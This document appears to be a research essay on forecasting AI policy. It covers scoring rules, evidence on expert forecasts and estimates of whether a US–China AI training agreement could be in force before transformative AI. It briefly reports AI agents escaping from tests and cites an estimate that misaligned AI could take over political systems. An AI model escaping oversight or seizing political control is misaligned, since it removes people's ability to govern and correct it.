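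Forecasts of unlikely institutional changes are hard to judge from small samples. If ten independent proposals each have a 5% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail, which would give a forecaster who always answers 0% a perfect record. That record suffers only when a proposal succeeds, and even then the Brier penalty is the same for missing a global treaty as for missing a new fishing quota.

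Forecasters who can tell which proposals will succeed do get better scores. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to ten of the hundred proposals, including the five that succeed, and 0% to the rest. The score is 10 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.025, half that of the forecaster who never expects reform.

The *logarithmic score* penalizes confident errors more heavily. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, averaged over all the questions, and lower is again better.

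| Constant answer, when 5% of reforms succeed | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.049 | 0.240 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 20% | 0.070 | 0.292 |

When the true probability is 5%, answering 1% worsens the Brier score by about 3% but the logarithmic score by about 21%. Overstating the probability doesn't help on either score, since always answering 20% does worse than always answering 1%.

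### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, he, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely it was that each of 21 possible nuclear powers would declare that it had the bomb, and confirm it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would secede.

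About a third of the forecasters had worked professionally on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group had written about secession, civil war or border disputes. The researchers compared these experts with the other participants, who were well-educated generalists, and compared both groups with two simple rules. One rule is to predict no change every time. The other is to give every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that actually changed. The second rule is hard to beat because it uses a share that nobody could have known in advance.

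| Subject and time span | Cases that changed | Experts' Brier score | Generalists' Brier score | Always predicting no change | Always predicting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
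| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Nuclear experts did well at forecasting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006.

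Border experts had no such advantage. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but errors about borders grew two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what a country needs to build a bomb much better than what causes borders to change. Forecasting an AI treaty is probably more like forecasting borders, because the outcome depends on bargaining between governments. If so, a specialist in AI governance may be no better at forecasting one than a well-informed outsider.

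The forecasters had no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate change. Their probabilities averaged about two percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and two points too low for borders.

The forecasters tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. If an event has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance within ten years and a 67% chance within 25. Most forecasters who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more gave figures for longer periods that were below what a constant risk implies. This may partly explain why Metaculus users' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an AI treaty falls after 2030.

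Averaging the forecasts made them more accurate, especially over 25 years. This is a reason to prefer the median of a panel such as LEAP to any one member's view.

Forecasters had less success with laws. In an earlier, larger project published in 2005, Tetlock found that experts had trouble beating base rates on policy changes, the turnover of leaders and economic indicators. That project covered periods of up to five years, about the time between now and 2030. The later study also gave forecasters favourable conditions, because Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change, but slowly, to find out whether anyone could forecast that far ahead at all.

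The study has other weaknesses, which its researchers acknowledge. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The sample was small, with only four nuclear experts in 1988. The study also covers only one period, and different forecasters could have looked accurate in another.

A single rare event can reverse a ranking of forecasters, as could have happened with the forecasts of nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the generalists put it at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the generalists would have scored better, with a logarithmic score of 2.63 against the experts' 3.21 (lower is better). They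 recommend logarithmic scoring for disasters because it heavily penalises people for dismissing one that then happens. The same reasoning applies to forecasts of a rare reform on which many lives depend.

### Social trends during the pandemic

Laws and treaties also depend on public attitudes. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested whether social scientists' training helps them predict such change. It gave teams of researchers 39 months of data on twelve measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each party and racial bias. From May 2020, 86 teams forecast the monthly values for the following year. Six months later, 120 teams took part in a second tournament with newer data.

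The organisers compared the teams with three statistical methods that use no theory: repeating the historical average, letting the series drift at random from its latest value, and extending a straight line. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three methods on only one of the twelve measures, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five, but their errors on political polarisation were about twice as large as those of the straight line.

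The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the public. The scientists were more accurate on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarisation, and no better on the other eight. Overall, the Forecasting Collaborative found no significant difference between the two groups.

Teams did better if they had published research on the subject, combined several disciplines, used simple models and based their predictions on earlier data. Some of their success was probably luck, since only one of the top teams in the first tournament was also among the winners of the second.

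The first year of COVID-19 was unusually hard to forecast, and the organisers note that they measured errors against the calmer preceding years, which made the errors look larger. But the years before transformative AI may be at least as turbulent. Public concern about AI could rise sharply after mass layoffs or an accident, and these results give little reason to think experts would predict its path better than a simple trend line. The results are less informative about sudden events such as the passing of a law, since all twelve measures were averages that change from month to month.

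### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, held an earlier tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, then tried to persuade each other. The institute published the first accuracy results in September 2025, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By then, researchers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

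Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. On that and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

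Superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes. The median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost far more than either group had predicted.

Progress in climate technology depends on subsidies, permits and large construction projects, while AI can improve as soon as a developer finishes training a new model. New regulators are more like climate projects because they need budgets, buildings and trained staff. If forecasters make the same errors about AI governance, they will expect transformative AI too late and adequate safety capacity too early, so they will be too optimistic about whether safety capacity arrives first. This is only an analogy, since none of the climate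 questions concerned an institution.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individuals in both groups were less accurate than simple forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as before. The forecaster who always answers 0% in the Brier example has the same advantage. Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy substantially. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change forecasts, but they did not beat the trend forecasts.

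The tournament has so far provided almost no evidence about how well people forecast policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of subjects with resolved questions includes nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI, but no laws or treaties. The forecasts closest to government decisions were about nuclear arsenals, and are described in the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*. Participants estimated how many warheads and nuclear-armed countries there would be, and how likely a nuclear weapon was to kill more than 1,000 people by the end of 2024. Superforecasters gave that a 1.5% chance and four nuclear experts gave it 2%. It didn't happen, but one outcome isn't enough to show whether 1.5% was a better estimate than 2% or even 10%.

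The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between people's accuracy on short-term forecasts and how large they thought the long-term risks were. The people who forecast 2024 most accurately therefore disagree about 2100 as much as everyone else does, and readers can't use short-term accuracy to choose whose long-term forecasts to trust. More questions will resolve in 2030, which may be too late to help anyone plan for short AI timelines.

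### How the public and companies reacted to AI

A survey of forecasts for 2025 came closer to measuring how society responds to AI. Its 421 participants, mostly early in their careers and expecting AI to advance quickly, were nearly right about several tests of AI ability. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records large errors in their forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion by the end of the year, nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion.

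Public concern grew much less than the participants expected. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advances in technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. Some had predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm voters. People who work on AI risk may therefore overestimate how soon everyone else will share their concern, and political support for strict rules depends partly on public concern.

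The participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. They gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers would rise from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Their forecast was low mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without expert training, but Epoch AI notes that some also expected the company to avoid reporting bad news. Another forecast, about the risk of AI persuading people, could not be scored because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Institutional change can make forecasting questions impossible to resolve, which is one more reason so few good records exist.

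### AI policy questions with known answers

The most closely watched AI policy decision made so far concerned SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed strict safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until the end of September to sign or veto it. In a forum thread titled *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, a participant asked why traders on the prediction site Manifold put the chance so far above the base rate for vetoes, which was about 15%.

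The traders were right to depart from the base rate. Most bills that reach a governor are routine, but large technology companies and some senior Democrats had campaigned against this one. At another point before the decision, Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* showed a 75% chance of a veto and a 26% chance that the bill would become law. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The 26% forecast has a Brier score of 0.07, where lower is better, while the 85% chance of signing implied by the base rate would have scored 0.72.

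This is a good result, but it should count only once because users of several sites forecast the same decision. They include 519 traders who exchanged about $554,000 in the market described in Struct's *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows a final forecast of 1% from 118 people, but they could keep updating until 30 September, the day after the veto, when a forecast of 1% required no foresight.

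Counting the veto as "no change" would also be misleading. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that season, including measures on deepfakes and on labelling AI content, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Forecasters who concentrate on the most famous bill can miss reforms that attract less opposition, and a reform that hasn't passed by a forecast's deadline may only be delayed.

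The clearest test for federal law was whether Congress would pass a bill before 2026 that substantively regulated AI. The rules of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* also required the president to sign the bill or Congress to override a veto. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that the crowd put the chance at about 4% in May 2025 and 1% with 19 days left. In Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, four people gave a similar event a 5% chance. Another forecast, listed beside Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, gave Congress a 3% chance of passing a major AI bill by 10 January 2025. Manifold later resolved its wider question, which also counted executive orders against releasing dangerous models, as "no".

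The exception was a tiny play-money market, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*. During 2025 it put the chance that American law would impose safety requirements on AI models before 2026 at 34%, and no such law came into force by then. Its prices also implied that such a law was more likely before 2029 (69%) than before 2030 (66%), which is impossible. A market with so few traders is hardly better than one person's guess, though its prices look as exact as a larger market's.

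The yearly predictions in State of AI Report, an investor's survey of the industry, give rougher evidence. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes seven predictions labelled "policy" that the report's own team graded from 2023 to 2026. The team judged three correct, three partly correct and one wrong. The correct predictions were that competition regulators would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, that lawsuits would make developers change how they collect data, and that global governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. The wrong one was that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU would support regulating AI laboratories in the way biosafety laboratories are regulated.

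These grades are generous. The team gave half credit for a predicted investigation of an AI media company over the 2024 election, explaining, "Not yet, but there's still time." The predictions also have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. But they fit the history of treaties and reforms fairly well. Regulators can open an investigation under powers they already have, while a new kind of regulation needs many people to agree.

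Too few AI policy forecasts have resolved to tell whether forecasters generally expect too much change or too little. The American legislative forecasts cover about three separate events: SB 1047 becoming law, a major act of Congress by early 2025, and a federal AI law before 2026. None of them happened. But if each had a 20% chance and they were independent, there was still about a 50% chance that none would happen. These results therefore don't show whether forecasters who thought reform unlikely were right or underestimated its chances and got lucky.

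The biggest surprise since then was the US directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026, which contradicted those who expected little change. It would not have counted under RAND's rules because Congress passed no legislation. Someone who relied on the low odds of new legislation would have been right about Congress but unprepared for the directive.

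## Estimates of whether an agreement could come in time

Hardly anyone has published an explicit estimate of whether an international agreement on AI could arrive before transformative AI does. In the most detailed attempt, published in 2023, Oliver Guest of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated how likely the United States and China were to negotiate limits on AI training and how long the talks would take. He did not estimate how much time they would have, which the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to do in a follow-up the same year.

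Guest named his agreement CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). Its members would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI with aims its developers did not intend. Nobody can see that danger directly in advance, so they would rely on proxies such as the amount of computing power in a run. Inspectors would visit data centres, chips would record their own use, and members would stop selling AI chips to countries outside the agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later proposed a similar coalition led by the United States and China. It would restrict dangerous research as well as large training runs, but people could keep using existing AI.

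### The risk awareness moment

Guest thinks governments would not accept such limits under ordinary politics, so his estimates start from a *risk awareness moment*. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines this as a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme AI risks that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. A measure is extreme if politicians now consider it unthinkable, or if it is very burdensome, for example because it costs billions of dollars or exposes data centres to spies.

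The more familiar term "warning shot" suggests a single alarming event. Guest wanted a term that also covers slower changes of opinion caused by a series of small failures, speeches by respected people, or films like *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war. The concern also has to be about the risk that the proposed measure addresses, since people who fear AI in nuclear command systems would not necessarily support limits on training civilian models.

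Guest thought it about 90% likely that CHARTS would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and 60% likely that it would need one among the public too. One alarmed government might be enough, because it could offer concessions on unrelated issues to the other. He was about 70% confident that if American elites became alarmed, Chinese elites would follow within a year, since both would see many of the same events.

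Even alarmed governments might not reach an agreement, because officials could decide that AI's benefits justify the danger, or each side could expect the other to cheat. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at about 40%, assuming that elites and the public in both countries had become alarmed and at least ten full-time specialists were pushing for the agreement. By "serious" he meant talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first.

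The 40% is the rounded product of two guesses. Guest gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree informally on what they wanted, and a 70% chance that they and China would then negotiate seriously, which gives 42%. He looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none, so both numbers rest on his own judgement. They are the weakest part of the study, and any estimate of success rises or falls in proportion to them.

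### How long the talks would take

Guest had more data on the length of negotiations. He chose five reference classes and gave each a weight.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time | What Guest measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons: SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20% | 3.9 years | Start of formal talks to signature |
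| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 years | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the safeguards agreement's entry into force |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96 = 4.54 years. The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but contribute 1.88 years, about two fifths of the total. Without them, the average falls to 2.66 / 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

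There are good reasons to leave out safeguards agreements. Each is a fairly standard contract between one country and an agency, and a country could put it off for years without anyone feeling threatened. But they are the only class in which Guest measured the wait until inspections had a legal basis, and CHARTS would depend on inspections. Including them makes some allowance for delays after signature, which the other four classes ignore.

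For the last two classes, Guest used Nicole Simonelli's data on 168 multilateral agreements. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, found that security negotiations took longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal. This finding somewhat supports giving the great-power class the most weight. It also suggests that negotiations on an AI treaty might go faster if Washington or Beijing proposed it than if the United Nations did.

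Guest then shortened the average to four years, with a 90% interval of two to eight, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to hurry. He also thought that language models might help negotiators find compromises, and that advocates could do some of the work beforehand. Other factors pointed to a longer estimate. Compliance is somewhat harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons, and governments have made fewer international agreements since the Cold War. Even frightened leaders might take their time while they learned which safety measures worked.

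Four years is a reasonable middle value, since talks on the IAEA, the partial test ban, non-proliferation, chemical weapons, the ozone layer, landmines and the high seas also averaged four years. But only three of those seven negotiations lasted between two and eight years. Three were shorter, and the chemical weapons talks took almost thirteen years. If Guest's times follow a lognormal curve, as he roughly imagined, the chance of talks lasting almost thirteen years is about 0.3%. Such a low probability is hard to defend, since the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for limits on training.

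Guest measured from the risk awareness moment instead of the opening of talks, and expected this to add only a few months. That estimate may also be optimistic. Nineteen months passed between the news of the ozone hole and the start of formal talks on the Montreal Protocol, even though governments had already signed a convention on the subject.

### The Bristol follow-up

The Bristol follow-up concludes that there is at least a 40% chance of enough time to put CHARTS in place while it is still useful. Guest's 40% is a separate estimate of the chance that governments negotiate seriously at all. An agreement needs both time and willing governments, so its chance of success is lower than either figure.

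The Bristol author accepted Guest's four years for negotiation and added six to twelve months for setting up inspections. The author also considered three ways in which CHARTS could stop being useful:

- AI could become efficient enough that limits on chips no longer restrain it. The author gave this a 20% to 40% chance around the time transformative AI arrives.
- Misaligned AI could take over political systems. The author gave this more than an 80% chance within a year of transformative AI.
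- The economy could come to depend on AI so heavily that governments could no longer afford to restrict it. The author gave this a 60% to 80% chance, and expected it about two years before transformative AI.

The author calls these estimates best guesses and offers little argument for them, least of all for the 80%. Economic dependence matters most for timing because it would make an agreement useless two years before transformative AI arrived.

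The 40% estimate also relied on a review of forecasts in which the median date for transformative AI was 2045. If a risk awareness moment came in 2026, an agreement would be working by about 2031, twelve years before the economy became too dependent on AI. With Ord's median of 2038, that margin would shrink to five years. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the agreement would come three years too late.

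### Whether the awareness has arrived

The Bristol author estimated a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment in 2023. For China, the estimate was 54% in the summary and 57% in the main text. If the moment had not yet come, the author gave a 60% chance that it would by 2026. Together, these figures seem to imply a 78% chance that the moment would come in the United States by 2026 (0.44 + 0.56 × 0.6).

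By December 2026, many of the events that the author expected to cause alarm had happened. Developers had released far more capable models, AI agents had escaped from tests, and the head of a leading company had called for slower progress. President Trump's language also changed, and in November he said of what he calls "super intelligence" that "it may be too super". But he and Xi still had no date for negotiating the joint guardrails they had agreed on, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

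Trump has also rejected the kind of measure that defines a risk awareness moment. After the September summit with Xi, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described keeping the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, judged in July that binding agreements with "real teeth" were probably not possible yet, and recommended that each country improve safety separately, in parallel.

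The forecast for 2026 therefore looks wrong, at least for the White House. Leaders are more worried than they were in 2023, but they are discussing hotlines and guardrails, while CHARTS would require them to accept foreign inspectors and limits on training. If the 60% forecast counts as a miss, its Brier score is 0.36, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. One miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who allowed a 40% chance of being wrong. The forecast also had no resolution criteria, so someone who sees Trump's November remarks as the start of a risk awareness moment could count it as correct.

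### A worked calculation

Guest wrote that he had not combined his estimates with a forecast of when AI would become dangerous. The calculation below combines the two to illustrate what his estimates imply.

Let T be the number of years until the United States and China sign an agreement, if they negotiate seriously, and let A be the number of years until transformative AI arrives. Assume for now that the risk awareness moment has already happened, so both are counted from today.

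T follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. T is then as likely to be under half its median as over twice its median, which fits Guest's median of four years and 90% interval of two to eight years. A 90% interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the median, so the standard deviation of ln T is ln 2 / 1.645, or 0.42.

A is also lognormal, but much more spread out. In Forethought's essay, Ord gives a median of twelve years and a 10% chance of arrival within three, which implies a standard deviation for ln A of ln 4 / 1.28, or 1.08. The resulting curve gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's one in five. It gives very late dates less weight than he does, but this hardly affects the estimate, since an agreement would almost always come first in those cases.

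If T and A are independent, the chance that the agreement comes first is

P(T < A) = Φ( ln(median of A / median of T) / √(0.42² + 1.08²) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a median of twelve years for AI, the expression in brackets is ln 3 / 1.16, or 0.95, and Φ(0.95) is 83%. The last column of the table multiplies each result by Guest's 40% chance of serious negotiations.

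| Median wait for transformative AI | 10% chance of arrival within | Agreement comes first, if talks are serious | Agreement is signed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 6 months | 28% | 11% |
| 4 years | 1 year | 50% | 20% |
| 12 years | 3 years | 83% | 33% |

The twelve-year case is Ord's forecast, and the four-year and two-year cases are close to Kokotajlo's earlier and more recent ones.

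If AI is two years away, the main obstacle is lack of time, because AI would come before an agreement in 72% of cases even if both governments were negotiating seriously. At twelve years, the main obstacle is that they may not negotiate at all, so a longer timeline adds little to the chance of an agreement. With a median of 24 years, serious negotiations would produce an agreement before AI arrives 94% of the time, but the overall chance of getting one in time would still be only 38%.

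The calculation probably understates the advantage of long timelines, because it allows only one attempt. American and Soviet talks on chemical weapons broke down in 1980, but the two countries agreed on disarmament ten years later. If governments had time for two independent attempts, each with a 40% chance of leading to serious talks, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%.

### How the result changes with the assumptions

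Each row below changes one part of the calculation and keeps Guest's 40%. The percentages are the chance of an agreement in time.

| Change | AI median 2 years | AI median 4 years | AI median 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| Two years of extra delay | 6% | 14% | 29% |
| Four years of extra delay | 4% | 10% | 25% |
| Median negotiating time of 3 years | 15% | 24% | 35% |
| Median negotiating time of 8 years | 5% | 11% | 25% |
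| Negotiating time much less certain (1 to 16 years) | 12% | 20% | 32% |
| Negotiating time and AI arrival positively correlated (0.5 between their logarithms) | 9% | 20% | 35% |

The events of 2026 suggest that awareness of the risk has not yet reached the level Guest requires, though the figures in the table assume that it has. If the risk awareness moment is two years away, the chance of an agreement in time falls from 20% to 14% in the four-year case and almost halves in the two-year case. The moment may also never come. Rethink Priorities notes that if AI improved very suddenly, the public might have no time to change its mind. If the chance of a risk awareness moment is 60%, every figure in the table has to be multiplied by 0.6, which reduces 33% to 20%.

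**The calculation treats the two times as independent.** A simple correlation between them makes little difference, because the timing of AI is so much more uncertain than the length of the talks. The cause of governments' alarm could matter much more. Guest expects that it might take a serious accident or a display of very powerful AI to alarm them. AI able to cause either might be close to causing a catastrophe, so the risk awareness moment would come with little time left. In that case, someone who accepts Ord's median of twelve years today should use the two-year or four-year column, since only that much time would remain once governments were alarmed.

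In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says he expects a treaty against superintelligence to become more plausible as AI approaches that level, provided that progress is gradual. Leaders would no longer have to extrapolate to see the danger, and self-preservation would motivate them. In the calculation, less time would remain, but serious negotiations would be more likely. If the chance of such negotiations doubled to 80%, the chance of an agreement in time would be 40% with four years left and 22% with two, compared with 33% for starting today with twelve years left. Waiting for the danger to become clearer could therefore help, but only if it becomes clear early enough, and nobody can choose when that happens.

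Negotiations could also change how fast AI develops. Guest suggests that governments might start following the proposed limits during the talks to show good faith. If this doubled the remaining time from four years to eight, the chance of an agreement would rise from 20% to 29%. But a developer that expected limits soon might rush to finish its largest training runs first, which would shorten the remaining time.

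A signed agreement may not take effect quickly. Guest put a 70% chance on CHARTS being in force or mostly followed within six months of signature. He thought negotiators would settle the details of verification during the talks, but he had not checked how long this usually takes. The Bristol author cited the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test ban and the Open Skies Treaty as cases in which verification bodies started quickly. But a body can be set up long before its inspectors are allowed into a building. The chemical convention took more than four years from signature to its first inspections, Open Skies took almost ten years to enter into force, and the test ban still has not.

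Recent agreements on AI are also slow to take effect. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding on military decisions will work. Even voluntary promises by companies in one country take time. Six companies that had signed an AI accord with the Trump administration met officials on 3 December to set deadlines for carrying it out. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

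If an agreement took two years to take effect after signing, the estimates would fall by as much as they would with a two-year wait for awareness. They would fall by the same amount if the economy became too dependent on AI two years before transformative AI arrived. Any two of these together would cut the chance of an agreement coming in time to 10% in the four-year case.

Some measures can take effect faster than inspections. Ord points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cut bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side could see them from the air. He suggests that the United States and China could destroy equal amounts of computing capacity in a similar way. Each side could confirm the destruction quickly, but this would not reveal chips the other had hidden or smuggled.

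The estimate assumes that past agreements are comparable to CHARTS, but they differ in ways that push the estimate in both directions. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examines 88 regional trade agreements and finds that talks last longer when more countries take part. An agreement between two countries should therefore be faster than Guest's multilateral classes suggest. But in his figures, nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years from the start of formal talks, while multilateral security agreements took 3.2 years from the first written proposal, which usually comes earlier. Distrust between two superpowers may delay an agreement as much as extra parties do.

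All five classes also leave out failures. Guest accounts for some of these through the 40%, but he cannot count talks that drag on for decades without a signature, and including them would lengthen the expected time. Leaving out the safeguards class, and then shortening the average in the same proportion as Guest shortened his, lowers the median to about three years and raises the chance in the four-year case from 20% to 24%. If CHARTS were as difficult as the chemical weapons treaty, even a median of eight years would be too short, and the chance would be below 11%.

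Negotiators have some control over the length of the talks. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found, in a random sample of international agreements, that those with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or an otherwise short expected life. Governments probably bargain harder over terms that will bind them indefinitely. They may also save end dates for easier subjects, so adding one to a difficult treaty might not halve the negotiating time. Still, limits on AI training would be easier to accept if they expired after a few years, because AI is changing so fast, and the two governments could negotiate a longer agreement while the first was in force.

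## The argument for preparing when the date is unknown

On Guest's assumptions, the United States and China have about a one-in-three chance of signing an agreement in time, even if the median wait for transformative AI is twelve years. They could improve those odds by starting the slowest parts of the work before either government has agreed to anything. The argument for doing so has four steps:

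1. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive.
2. Nobody will know until it is close.
3. Some preparations take years.
4. People therefore have to start those preparations before they know when, or whether, they will need them.

Forecasts for transformative AI range from 2027 to beyond 2100. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns that by the time the date is clear, only hasty and blunt responses will be possible. Estimates do shift as evidence comes in. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training method behind ChatGPT and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, said AI development was more likely to keep accelerating than he had previously thought. Within two months, he raised his estimate of the probability from 50% to about two thirds, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). But a government would still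 have to plan for both outcomes at either probability.

The equipment for checking a US–China deal is an example of the third step. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British company whose pilot device repeats a data centre's work on a separate server and checks that an approved model accounts for all the network traffic. Before two rival governments could rely on such devices, engineers would have to design them, let both sides try to break them, and manufacture them. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide work on the problem. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) reports his view that if the two countries agreed next month to pause training, they could confirm it only by shutting data centres down entirely. With trusted devices, data centres could keep serving existing models to the public, so a pause would cost far less.

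### What a preparation is worth

Suppose a preparation takes d years to finish and costs c. Let pₜ be the chance that transformative AI arrives in year t, and bₜ the benefit of being ready if it does. The expected value of starting today is

V = Σ pₜbₜ − c, summed over every year t later than d.

Arrival dates before d add nothing to the sum, because the preparation would come too late to help. If the benefit is b for every later date, the formula becomes V = b × P(A > d) − c, where A is the time until transformative AI arrives.

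Ord applied this reasoning to writing a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to influence people. He puts the chance of transformative AI arriving by then at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Suppose a five-year project costs 10 and brings a benefit of 30 if it is in time. It would be worth 20 if it were sure to be in time, and at Ord's odds it is worth 0.8 × 30 − 10 = 14. At those odds, such a project is worth starting as long as its benefit is at least a quarter larger than its cost.

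The threshold is much higher with shorter timelines. The table uses the same lognormal curves for AI's arrival as the estimate of a US–China agreement does.

| Time the project takes | In time, if the AI median is 2 years | In time, if the AI median is 4 years | In time, if the AI median is 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 years | 50% | 74% | 95% |
| 5 years | 20% | 42% | 79% |
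| 10 years | 7% | 20% | 57% |

With a median of two years, a five-year project has to bring a benefit about five times its cost.

On the same curves, delaying a five-year project by two years lowers its chance of finishing before AI arrives from 79% to 69% with the twelve-year median, and from 42% to 30% with the four-year median. The delayed project finishes in time only if AI takes more than seven years to arrive. If the project's cost stays the same, waiting is worthwhile only if two more years of knowledge make the finished project at least 14% more valuable in the first case, or 38% in the second.

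The formula does not give the size of b, and nobody has measured it for AI. The closest evidence comes from pandemics, disasters and the Y2K computer problem.

### Work to do early and work to leave until later

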